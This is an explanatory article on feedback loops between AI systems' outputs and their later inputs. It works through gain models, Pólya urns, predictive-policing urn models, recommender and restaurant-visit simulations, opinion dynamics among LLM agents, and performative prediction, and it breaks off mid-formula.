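# Feedback loops between an AI system's outputs and its future inputs, and how to detect concentrated influence in them

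## What a feedback loop is and where AI systems have them

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the inputs it later receives. Many AI systems have one. A recommender system (software that chooses which items to show each user) learns from clicks on the items it showed. Developers retrain language models on web text that earlier models wrote, and a software agent reads notes that it left for itself. A feedback loop can turn a small early difference into a large one, so that a few songs, sources or agents get most of the attention or influence. It can also correct errors or have little effect.

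A music app that ranks songs by past plays is about the simplest case of a feedback loop. Suppose a new song gets 100 plays in its first week from the band's followers and 40 more from a café that left it on repeat. On Monday the app ranks it above a song that listeners like just as much but that got only 100 plays. People mostly play songs near the top of a list, so the higher rank brings the new song extra plays, which the app also counts the following Monday.

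*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) splits this loop into three stages. In collection, users' behaviour becomes data; in learning, the data shape the model; and in serving, the model's results reach users and affect what they do next. The café's 40 plays entered at the collection stage. After one pass through the loop, the log also contains more plays that the café indirectly caused, and these look exactly like plays by fans.

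### Open and closed loops

Engineers call the app a closed-loop system. In an open-loop system, the inputs do not depend on the outputs. If the app listed songs at random, or in an order an editor fixed in advance, the café's plays would still be in the log but would not lead to more plays. Running the same system with the return path cut gives an open-loop baseline that the operator (the organisation that runs the system and can change its loop) can compare with the closed-loop system.

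A model that learns from new data is in a feedback loop only if its decisions affect that data. Otherwise, as Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, the model is still open-loop, though with a memory. An app that learned only from radio playlists would be open-loop as long as the radio stations ignored the app.

### A one-line model

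Most of what follows from closing a loop is already visible in one equation:

x(t+1) = s + βx(t)

Here x(t) is the number of plays the song gets in week t. The stable signal, s, is the part of an outcome that does not depend on the system's own outputs. In this example, it is the 100 plays a week from people who would look for the song wherever the app put it. The loop gain, β, is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change. With β = 0.5, each play this week leads, through the ranking, to half a play next week.

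The equation simplifies one that *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses for models that operators keep retraining. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts watch time and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time. The video's quality supplies the stable signal.

With s = 100 and a start of 100 plays, the weekly count runs as follows.

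| Week | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 190 | 210 |
| 2 | 175 | 271 | 331 |
| 5 | 197 | 469 | 772 |
| 10 | 200 | 686 | 1,853 |
| 20 | 200 | 891 | 6,400 |
| Settles at | 200 | 1,000 | never |

When β is between 0 and 1, plays settle at s/(1 − β), and the remaining gap to that level is multiplied by β each week. With a gain of 0.9, plays settle at ten times the stable signal but take months to get there. With a gain of 1.1, plays never settle.

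The effect of the café's 40 extra plays follows a simpler rule. After t weeks, they add 40βᵗ plays to the weekly count, where β is the gain. After five weeks, they add about 1 play at a gain of 0.5, 24 at 0.9 and 64 at 1.1. After twenty weeks, the figures are about 0, 5 and 269.

In this model, plays concentrate on a few songs when the gain differs between songs. A high gain alone doesn't have this effect. If two songs with stable signals of 110 and 100 share a gain of 0.9, they settle at 1,100 and 1,000 plays, so the better song keeps its 10 per cent lead. Even at a gain of 1.1, the 40 per cent head start that the café's song has over an equally good rival shrinks to a lasting lead of about 4 per cent. But two songs with the same stable signal of 100 and gains of 0.8 and 0.9 settle at 500 and 1,000. Hardt allows for unequal gains and shows that the settled predictions then need not align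 with the stable signal. A ranked list can easily produce unequal gains, because each past play brings more new plays to a song near the top than to one that nobody scrolls down to.

The gain can also be estimated from the data. At β = 0.9, the count rises by 90 one week and by 81 the next, and 81/90 is 0.9. Hardt proves that this ratio recovers the gain from as few as three successive versions of a model, but that the method fails if the stable signal or the gain changes over time. Real audiences change, so the ratio gives a rough estimate at best.

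### Positive and negative feedback, and convergence

In systems theory, positive feedback amplifies the effect of inputs on outputs and negative feedback dampens it. Pagan and colleagues note that other fields use the same words for loops with good or bad results, which causes confusion. A loop that pushes people deeper into debt, for example, is positive feedback in the systems-theory sense. Navigation apps can create negative feedback. Hardt observes that drivers who follow a recommended route congest it, so predicting a fast trip makes the trip slower. In the one-line model, negative feedback means that β is below zero. When β is −0.5, the series runs 100, 50, 75, 62.5 and approaches about 67. Negative feedback does not always stabilize a system, because when β is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

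Positive feedback does not always cause runaway growth either. The columns for 0.5 and 0.9 above describe a linear system with positive feedback, and both settle, so Pagan and colleagues go too far when they write that positive feedback guarantees runaway growth in linear systems. They are right that nonlinear effects such as saturation can limit a loop that would otherwise run away. If a song's plays grow by a tenth every week, people soon run out of hours for listening, and the loop's gain falls.

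Convergence is the settling of outputs, choices or beliefs on a fixed or narrow set, and it can happen without agreement. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform that shows each user one-sided content based on their interest, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Each item moves a user's interest a fixed fraction of the remaining distance toward 1 if it is above 0.5, or toward 0 if it is below. If that fraction is a tenth, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty items, so both have nearly converged, but at opposite ends of the scale.

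### Five routes back

A route is the channel through which outputs return. AI systems have five main ones:

- Selection. The system chooses what people see or whom it serves, and so which reactions it gets to observe. The music app's loop runs this way.
- Retraining. The operator fits the model again, on data that earlier versions of the model wrote or influenced.
- Stored or retrieved text. The model itself stays fixed, but it reads notes, documents or search results that it helped to write.
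- People's beliefs. Outputs change what people think or want, and people bring the changed views back as clicks, questions and new writing.
- Other agents. One AI agent's answer becomes another agent's input, and some version of it comes back in the reply.

A model whose weights never change can still be in a feedback loop through stored text. This is easy to overlook because such a model seems to have no way of learning from itself. The forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* gives this as an example of a system that looks open-loop at one level of description and is closed-loop at another. One commenter there objects that a loop is closed only if some evaluation of the output comes back. That definition is reasonable for judging whether a system can optimise itself, but it is too narrow for amplification, since a false sentence in an agent's notes can shape its next answer without anyone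 having graded it.

Pagan and colleagues instead sort loops by which part of a decision system the decision changes. They follow a person through a system that predicts and decides, and name five loops, which they checked against 24 papers. In a sampling loop, the decision changes who is in the population the data comes from. For example, non-native speakers whom a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding stop using it, so its later data comes from native speakers. An individual loop changes the person, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinion. A feature loop changes only what the system measures about the person, as when repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score. In a model loop, the decision determines which cases enter the training data, so a lender has repayment data only for people who got a loan. An outcome loop changes the result the system was trying to predict. If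 a lender charges a risky borrower more interest, default becomes more likely, and the loop is complete when the lender uses that default as data.

The two schemes overlap but don't match one to one. Retraining corresponds to the model loop, and people's beliefs correspond to the individual loop. Selection falls under several of Pagan's types, because a song's place in the list affects who stays on the app, what their listening history looks like and whether they press play. Stored text is closest to a feature loop, because it changes the system's input about a person without changing the person. Other agents don't really fit Pagan's scheme, which describes a pipeline with a single decision-maker.

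Pagan and colleagues also simulated their loops in a toy recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling run, users who got no recommendation left the system, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The group with less interest in the content shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the feature run, by contrast, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, but the error disappeared as it collected clicks. The researchers picked the starting conditions by hand, so the runs show that a loop can shrink a group or correct an error, but not how often either happens.

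### Two rules for spreading beliefs

Loops through people or other agents usually run over a network, in which everyone hears several others at once. The standard starting point is the DeGroot rule, under which each agent's new belief is a weighted average of the beliefs it hears, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is how much agent i listens to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the rule to the social psychologist French, who was more interested in measuring social power than in agreement. A member's social power is the weight that their initial opinion has in the group's final one.

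The worked example has three agents in a row. In each round, the two end agents average their own belief with the middle agent's, and the middle agent averages all three. If the middle agent starts at 1 and the others at 0, the beliefs are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5 after one round, then 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42, and they converge on 3/7 (about 0.43). A plain average of the starting beliefs would have been 0.33. The middle agent has a social power of 3/7, compared with 2/7 for each neighbour, only because of its position.

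The Friedkin–Johnsen rule keeps some weight on the agent's first belief:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λ) xᵢ(0)

With λ = 0.5, the same three agents stop at about 0.23, 0.69 and 0.23 without agreeing. The two models differ in loop gain. If everyone's current belief rises by 0.1 under the DeGroot rule, the increase lasts forever, because the average of the shifted beliefs shifts by the same amount. The gain for a common shift is therefore exactly 1. Under Friedkin–Johnsen, the shift shrinks by the factor λ each round, and the first beliefs act as a stable signal.

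Under both rules, no belief can ever leave the range of the starting beliefs, as *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out. That makes them doubtful models of AI agents. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had networks of language models argue about contested topics and found a drift toward an opinion that depended on the model and the topic. Adding a constant pull toward that opinion cut the error in predicting the group's mean by up to 88 per cent. Friedkin–Johnsen looked like a better fit in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), where most agents roughly followed it. But the prompt told those agents that they could take their initial beliefs into account, which partly instructs them to follow the rule.

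Social power is a share of a total, and concentration is the degree to which a few items, sources, agents or loops hold most of a total. A common measure of this inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group holds everything. For the social power of the three agents in a row, it is about 0.1. The coefficient can also be calculated for plays per song, or for the weights in an influence graph, which maps who changes whom.

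A high Gini coefficient does not prove that a loop is at work, since a better song also gets more plays. To find out, an operator needs a probe: a diagnostic test run on the whole system, such as a comparison with the open-loop baseline. (Interpretability researchers use the word for something else, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activations.)

### Where the idea comes from

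Sociologists described these loops long before recommender systems existed. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes a sound bank that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. Merton uses the term for a false definition of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. A footnote mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that defeats itself. Merton contrasts prophecies that affect their own outcomes with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit.

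The essay's main subject is racial discrimination. White unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Workers shut out of other jobs by the unions had little choice but to take work from employers facing a strike, which gave the unionists evidence for their claim. Merton argued that exclusion was the cause, because Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared where unions admitted Black workers. His argument is an early example of testing a feedback loop by cutting its return path and seeing what remains.

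Merton's other contribution was cumulative advantage, the process by which early advantages bring further ones. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton recalled Nobel laureates' reports that famous scientists get too much of the credit for joint work, a pattern he had named the Matthew effect in 1968. For example, the biologists Lewontin and Hubby wrote two papers together as equals and published them back to back. The paper with the better-known Lewontin as senior author received about 525 citations, and the other about 310. The comparison holds the stable signal only nearly constant, since one paper described a method and the other its results. Merton also warned against extrapolating, because gaps widen only until "countervailing processes" dampen them.

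*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, brought the problem to software engineers. It distinguishes direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, a change to either alters what users click on in both. The systems can also belong to different companies. Two investment firms' stock-prediction models, for example, can influence each other's trades. For direct loops, the paper suggests adding some randomisation or isolating part of the data from the model's influence, but it offers no comparable remedy for hidden loops. Sculley and colleagues thought both kinds were harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when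 a model is updated infrequently.

Detection has remained hard because researchers lack some of the data they need. According to *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), the data they can get typically record what users chose, but not which recommendations those users had seen beforehand or how often the platform retrained its model.

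## How recommenders amplify early leads

Platform data are scarce, so most of what researchers know about recommender loops comes from mathematical models and simulations. Even the simplest model, the Pólya urn, explains how two equally good songs can end up with very different audiences.

### The Pólya urn

An app whose listeners choose between two songs in proportion to how often others have played them can be modelled as an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The colours stand for the songs and the balls for past plays.

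The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely. After 98 draws, for example, the urn holds 100 balls, and it is as likely to hold 1 red ball as 50 or 99.

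Yet any single run settles down. The hundredth ball can move red's share by at most one percentage point, and the ten-thousandth by at most a hundredth of a point. Nothing pulls the share back toward a half, because an urn that is 70 per cent red gains a red ball 70 per cent of the time, which on average leaves the share where it was. The final share is stable within a run and unpredictable before it. An operator who saw only one run would find a steady 70–30 split and could easily mistake it for the audience's taste. (In the Music Lab experiments, separate audiences made hits of different songs.)

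The café's 40 extra plays matter more in the urn because it lacks the one-line model's stable signal. In the one-line model, the extra plays fade when both songs have the same gain, but an urn that starts with 140 balls for the café's song and 100 for its rival mostly preserves the lead. In about 19 runs out of 20, the café's song ends with between 52 and 65 per cent of all plays, and it finishes behind in fewer than 1 run in 100.

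### Reinforcement steeper than proportional

Suppose the chance of the next play is proportional not to a song's past plays, n, but to nᵖ. The Pólya urn is the case p = 1. With p = 2, a song with 140 plays against 100 gets the next one 66 per cent of the time instead of 58. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* sets out what happens to two equally good competitors at each value of p:

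| Power p | Who leads | Long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | The lead never settles for good | Half each |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | One song leads from some point on | Half each |
| Exactly 1 | One song leads from some point on | Random, but stable |
| Above 1 | One song gets every play from some point on | All to one song |

A standard argument for why monopoly starts just above p = 1 gives each song its own clock. The clock waits a random, memoryless time before the song's next play, averaging 1/nᵖ when the song has n plays. The order in which the clocks ring has the same probabilities as the order of plays in the urn model. With p = 2, a song's average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so its clock rings infinitely often in a finite time. The first song to reach infinitely many plays does so while its rival still has a finite number, so from some point on it gets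 every play. With p = 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so both songs keep getting plays.

The economist W. Brian Arthur used such urns in the 1980s to explain how an industry locks in to one technology. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) recounts that proportional reinforcement between two equally good technologies produces a random market share, while a power above 1 produces a random monopoly. Late reversals are rare when the power is above 1. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) proves that a competitor with more than half of a large number of balls will then very probably never fall much below its current share. But the loser's final count varies enormously, so a monopoly that is certain in theory can take a very long time to arrive.

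A ranked list favours songs by their position rather than their number of plays, so it doesn't follow a power law. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, analyse systems in which growth depends only on rank. In one of their examples, each item has a fixed appeal and gets a bonus for its place in the list. If two songs each have an appeal of 1 and the top place adds 2, the leader gets 3 of every 4 plays, whether it is ahead by one play or by a million.

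With two songs near a tie, the leader gets far more than its proportional share, because a song with 51 per cent of past plays gets 75 per cent of the next ones. A song with 90 per cent of past plays also gets 75 per cent of the next ones, so its share falls. Ranking alone therefore keeps the leader in first place but doesn't give it every play. The leader gets every play if the app shows only the top song and nobody searches for the other, which then cannot catch up.

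Analytis and colleagues prove that the ranking eventually stops changing, with probability 1, if, in effect, at least one item in every pair grows faster on average than the other whenever it is ahead. Each time such an item takes the lead, it has at least a fixed positive chance ε of keeping it forever. The probability that it loses the lead m times is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows.

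A weaker song can keep the top place permanently if the advantage of being there exceeds the difference in appeal. Suppose one song has an appeal of 1.2 and the other 1, and whichever leads gets a bonus. With a bonus of 2, the weaker song gets 3 plays to the other's 1.2 once it is in front, so it can stay there. With a bonus of 0.1, it gets 1.1 to 1.2 and soon loses the lead. An operator can change the size of the bonus by redesigning the page.

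### Seeing outcomes only for what the system selected

An app that counts plays gets some data about every song people play, but many systems observe outcomes only for the cases they select. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model to represent one such system, software that sends police where it predicts crime and learns from what they find there.

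The model has one officer and two districts. Each ball represents a recorded crime and is coloured by district. The colour of a ball drawn each morning decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, the system adds a ball of that district's colour, but crime in the other district isn't recorded that day.

If both districts have the same crime rate, this is a Pólya urn, except that on some days no ball is added. The system's long-run estimate is random and depends on the balls it started with, not on the crime rate. An officer who chose a district each day by tossing a fair coin would have found that the crime rates were equal.

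If the two districts' crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the urn converges on sending every patrol to the second district. A district's chance of gaining a ball is its share of visits times its crime rate, so the small difference in rates compounds with each visit. Convergence can be extremely slow. Starting from 100 balls for each district, the average behaviour of this urn implies about three trillion recorded crimes before the quieter district's share of the balls falls to a tenth. With a short memory, the takeover happens much sooner, because each new ball has more weight in a small urn.

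Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, to simulate police patrols with an urn model. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each round, so older data gradually lost influence. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 57 per cent of the force to the district with the most recorded incidents and 43 per cent to the district with the second most. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model's allocation moved toward sending the whole force to the first district.

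Crimes that residents report reach the system wherever the officer is, so they provide a stable signal that weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the first Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, when the correct share is 57 per cent.

The researchers' remedy is to discard records. If the officer goes to a district 90 per cent of the time, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes found there. If x is one district's share of visits, the two districts gain balls at rates proportional to x(1 − x) times their own crime rates. That factor is the same for both, so the ratio of their gains depends only on their crime rates. The filter acts only on the data. When the researchers applied it to their simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, the predictions fluctuated around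 the correct ratio instead of swinging widely between runs. The method assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the researchers warn that it might fail otherwise.

A recommender gets reactions only to the items it recommends. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) point out in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that these reactions can distort the test data as well as the training data. If an app never displays a song, it gets no evidence that listeners would have liked it, and the omission doesn't lower its measured accuracy.

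### When a user's interests drift without limit

In all of these urns, people's tastes stay the same. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if seeing an item also changes how much a user wants it. In the paper's model, a user's interest in an item is a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. Each time the recommender shows the item, the number changes by a random amount, with odds that depend on the number's current value.

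The researchers define two kinds of runaway interest. Under weak degeneracy, interest eventually exceeds any bound but may keep coming back. Under strong degeneracy, it goes to plus or minus infinity and does not come back.

Weak degeneracy occurs if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below (plus a technical continuity condition). If the recommender keeps showing the item forever, interest then moves beyond any fixed bound with probability 1. The proof shows that, for any bounded range, there is a minimum chance that a run of steps will lead out of it, so with unlimited attempts one such run must eventually happen. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that, at extreme levels, the average step points outward by at least some fixed amount.

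Jiang and colleagues call these conditions very mild. The weak result is less alarming than it sounds, because it can hold without reinforcement, as when a fair coin toss decides whether an interest moves up or down. The strong result does describe an echo chamber, but it assumes that every exposure makes a keen user keener on average. A listener who tires of a song breaks even the weaker condition if, beyond some level of interest, hearing it again never makes them like it more. In the paper's linear version, which has the same form as the one-line model, interest settles whenever the gain is between −1 and 1.

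If a user's interests drift without limit, the recommender mainly affects how fast. The researchers simulated 100 items, with five on display at each of 5,000 steps, and compared five ways of choosing them. Interests drifted fastest when the system was told in advance which items would drift fastest and showed those. Always showing the user's current favourites caused the next fastest drift. Two standard learning algorithms that mix favourites with experiments were slower, and random choice was slowest but still let interests drift. Under every method except random choice, the display soon narrowed to the same five items. Slightly inaccurate predictions caused faster drift than perfect ones, because the errors sometimes led the system to show faster-drifting items. Only larger errors slowed the drift.

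In this model, the sure way to prevent runaway interest is to limit how many times each item is shown. A fixed catalogue makes that impossible because the recommender must keep filling the list, so the number of items has to grow at least in proportion to time. In the simulations, growth at that rate stopped the drift under both learning algorithms, but not under the system that always picked favourites or the one that always picked the fastest-drifting items. The model covers one user and items that don't affect each other, and nobody can observe interest directly, so the results are more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting what will happen.

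### One person's variety and everyone's

Fleder and Hosanagar argued in 2009 that recommenders can lead each customer to more varied products while steering customers across the market to the same ones, which became known as the diversity paradox. In later simulations that included retraining, Chaney and colleagues (2018) found that users' behaviour became more alike but users were no better off, and Mansoury and colleagues (2020) found that the bias toward popular items grew as the loop ran.

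*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested the paradox with eight recommenders and two sets of real records, one of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and one of listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The researchers used the first six months of data to train, tune and test each recommender. They then ran the simulation for 24 monthly epochs, retraining the recommender after each one. For every choice, a simulated user either picked from the recommender's list of 20 items or chose independently, mostly from popular items and personal favourites. The researchers set the probability of using the list, called the adoption rate, at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

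They measured inequality with two Gini coefficients. The collective coefficient measures how unevenly purchases or plays are spread across all items. The individual coefficient measures how unevenly a person's choices are spread across the items that person has ever chosen, averaged over users. It doesn't measure breadth, so someone who plays only two artists, equally often, scores 0.

After the 24 months, the Amazon results looked like the paradox. Higher adoption generally went with a somewhat lower individual Gini, meaning more even personal consumption, and a higher collective Gini. The recommender SpectralCF had the largest effect, with a collective Gini of 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everyone did. On Last.fm, individual consumption became much more even with adoption, while the collective Gini changed little.

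Over time, however, the individual Gini rose in every condition, meaning that everyone's habits became more uneven month by month. Comparing heavy and light users of recommendations at a single point in time would miss this trend and suggest that recommenders broaden people's habits. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

Individual consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate, including zero, so this trend is not evidence of the recommender's effect. Simulated users who ignored the recommender presumably followed the same trend because their independent choices also favoured popular items and old favourites. The recommender's effect is the difference between a given run and the zero-adoption run at the same date. Measured this way, high adoption mostly made individual consumption more even, but not necessarily more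 adventurous. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, the researchers found that users mainly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

The loop may not be the only cause of the rise in collective Gini. Before the loop began, the three recommenders with the steepest rise covered under 2 per cent (SpectralCF), 4 per cent and 7 per cent of the Amazon items, while the other five each covered at least 39 per cent. A recommender that suggests so few products will concentrate sales with or without a loop. To separate the two causes, a simulation needs a second run in which the same recommender trains only once, so that it never learns from its own effects.

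### Restaurants in four metropolitan areas

In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (October 2026), Weng, Chen and colleagues simulated where people eat in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They took the phone-location records of 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), kept the timing of every trip, and let a recommender choose the venue for each meal out. Venues had to be within a realistic distance and could fill up. The recommender retrained every week on the previous four months of visits, for about three simulated years. In the comparison run, an open-loop baseline, it trained only once.

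With retraining, 21 to 71 per cent of venues had no visits from the simulated residents by the end, depending on the area and the algorithm, compared with 5 to 30 per cent without it. The researchers attribute 55 to 75 per cent of this loss to retraining, calculated as the difference between the two runs divided by the figure with retraining. The rest comes from how the algorithm ranked venues in the first place. Retraining raised the Gini coefficient of visits by only 6 to 15 per cent, so most of the damage was to venues that had few customers to begin with.

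Such venues were more common in quiet neighbourhoods and, to a lesser extent, poorer ones. This is selective observation again. A venue that gets no visits for four months drops out of the training data, so the recommender stops suggesting it.

The study also measured segregation by income, on a scale from 0 (a person's fellow diners come evenly from all four income groups) to 1 (they all come from one). The figures for Boston show how little the usual test of a recommender, its accuracy in predicting past visits, says about either outcome:

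| Algorithm | What it recommends | Accuracy | Segregation | Venues without visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own regular places | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| ItemKNN | Places similar to those the resident visits | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| UserKNN | Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Markov | Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |

Residents' real visits had a segregation score of 0.291. The most accurate algorithm made segregation worse because it sent people back to familiar places, which raises accuracy when it is measured on past data. UserKNN mixed income groups better by gathering people at the same venues, but this emptied more of the others. Moving from UR-POI to ItemKNN would reduce accuracy by 4 to 5 per cent and lower both segregation and the concentration of visits in all four areas.

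Weng and colleagues then tested a remedy that leaves the algorithm in place and re-ranks its output. Each venue's new score is

(1 − λ) × the algorithm's score + λ × a bonus for unpopularity

The bonus is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited in the past four months. Both parts are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength. Before rescaling, a venue with one recent visitor gets more than twice the bonus of a venue with ten, so the largest bonuses go to the venues closest to dropping out of the data.

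In Boston, the researchers chose the strongest setting they tested that reduced accuracy by no more than 15 per cent. The number of venues without visits fell by 54 to 75 per cent, depending on the algorithm. Segregation fell by 4 to 14 per cent under three algorithms and rose by 1 per cent under the Markov algorithm. These figures come from one simulation per algorithm. A more personalised remedy, which matched each list to the resident's past taste for unpopular places, had almost no effect. Those places make up little of most residents' history, so the matched lists contained few of them.

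The size of the losses depends heavily on the main runs' assumption that residents follow the recommender on every meal out, so a venue that drops out of the data can never return. Real people also find restaurants by walking past them or hearing about them from friends. In Boston, the algorithms ranked the same by segregation when residents followed only a quarter to three-quarters of the recommendations, but fewer venues should disappear in that case. A venue also counted as "without visits" if nobody in the sample visited it, and the sample is a small part of each city's population. The contrast between the runs with and without retraining is therefore more informative than the count of lost venues.

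### Recommenders built with language models

Some recommenders add new material to the loop by using language models to write user profiles or invent extra interactions for training. Others let the language model choose the items. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested one system of each type over five rounds of retraining on film ratings, book purchases and Yelp reviews. In the main runs, the simulation treated every recommended item as consumed by the user.

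On all three datasets, the systems that wrote profiles or invented interactions recommended items that were more popular than those users had actually chosen. The system in which the model picked items directly did not, possibly in part because between 4 and 13 per cent of its recommendations were items that didn't exist. The profile writer also guessed users' occupations, and on the film data 93 per cent of its guesses were wrong. It labelled many users "film critics", a job that appears nowhere in the dataset. Retraining did not correct these errors, because clicks contain no information about anyone's occupation.

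Park and colleagues also looked at which item in a user's history the model attended to most when it made a recommendation. For 86 to 92 per cent of users, the system itself had recommended that item earlier. When real choices replaced half of the recommended items, the figure dropped to 45 to 65 per cent. The researchers interpret this as self-reinforcement, but there is a simpler explanation. If the model relies mostly on recent history and half of that history came from the recommender, it would attend most to a recommended item about half the time even if an item's origin made no difference.

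The accuracy figures are better evidence that real choices help. When the direct recommender learned only from its own output on the film data, the share of users' real choices it found fell by up to 6 per cent over the five rounds. With half real data, that share rose by 24 per cent. That system's model, OPT-6.7B, is small and dates from 2022, so the error rates may not apply to current models. The researchers repeated the profile-writing step with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, and saw similar patterns of bias and invention.

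### Why field experiments disagree

Experiments on real platforms have produced less uniform results. According to Barlacchi and colleagues, a randomised experiment on sales by Lee and Hosanagar (2018) supported the diversity paradox, whereas other field studies found that recommendations narrowed individual choice. Weng and colleagues note that a randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse of the paradox, with individual listening becoming less diverse and collective listening more diverse. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between platforms, since in the simulations the same recommender could concentrate demand on Amazon and barely change it on Last.fm.

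The results of experiments and simulations differ partly because most experiments are short, and a loop needs many rounds to build up. In the one-line model, a gain of 0.9 gives a song 55 per cent more weekly plays than a gain of 0.5 after two weeks, but five times as many in the long run. A two-week experiment would therefore miss most of the long-run effect, even though it measured those two weeks correctly.

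The design of platform experiments can also hide concentration. An A/B test shows two versions of a system to two random groups of users. If both versions learn from a common pool of clicks, a song that gains an early lead in one group soon ranks higher in the other. The difference between the groups then shrinks even as concentration on the platform grows. Also, when both recommenders learn from their own effects, neither group provides an open-loop baseline.

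Many tests don't measure concentration. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers for methods of reducing bias in feedback loops and found only 24 that tested a method over repeated retraining or on live users. Just over half of those 24 measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, and this was especially common in live tests. A recommender can do well on such measures while users see less and less of its catalogue.

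Simulations have the opposite bias. Their users often follow every recommendation, never get bored and hear about nothing from outside the platform, and their catalogues seldom gain new items. These assumptions each remove something that would weaken the loop on a real platform. Simulations are therefore more useful for comparing how much different designs concentrate attention, and for showing how they do it, than for predicting how concentrated attention will become on a particular platform.

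## What happens when a model is retrained on data it helped create

In the restaurant simulations, retraining left more venues without visits than training only once did. But retraining can also gradually reduce an early mistake. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when each happens, both for models that predict an outcome, such as a song's plays, and for generative models, whose text or images end up in the training data of later models.

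### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a lender that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which can help cause the default. Most machine learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, but when predictions are performative, the distribution depends on which model is deployed.

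A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. No other model then has a lower error on that data. The best achievable model is the one with the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce.

The paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because heads then come up 75 per cent of the time. But a forecast of 83 per cent has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though heads come up only 77 per cent of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the squared error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Retraining cannot reach this better forecast, because each round fits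 the existing data without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed them.

Neither point is necessarily good for the people involved. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospital models that predict death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. Retraining the model on that record would reinforce the prediction.

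### When the model's influence is small

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the model's influence is small relative to the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Their condition is

ε < γ/L

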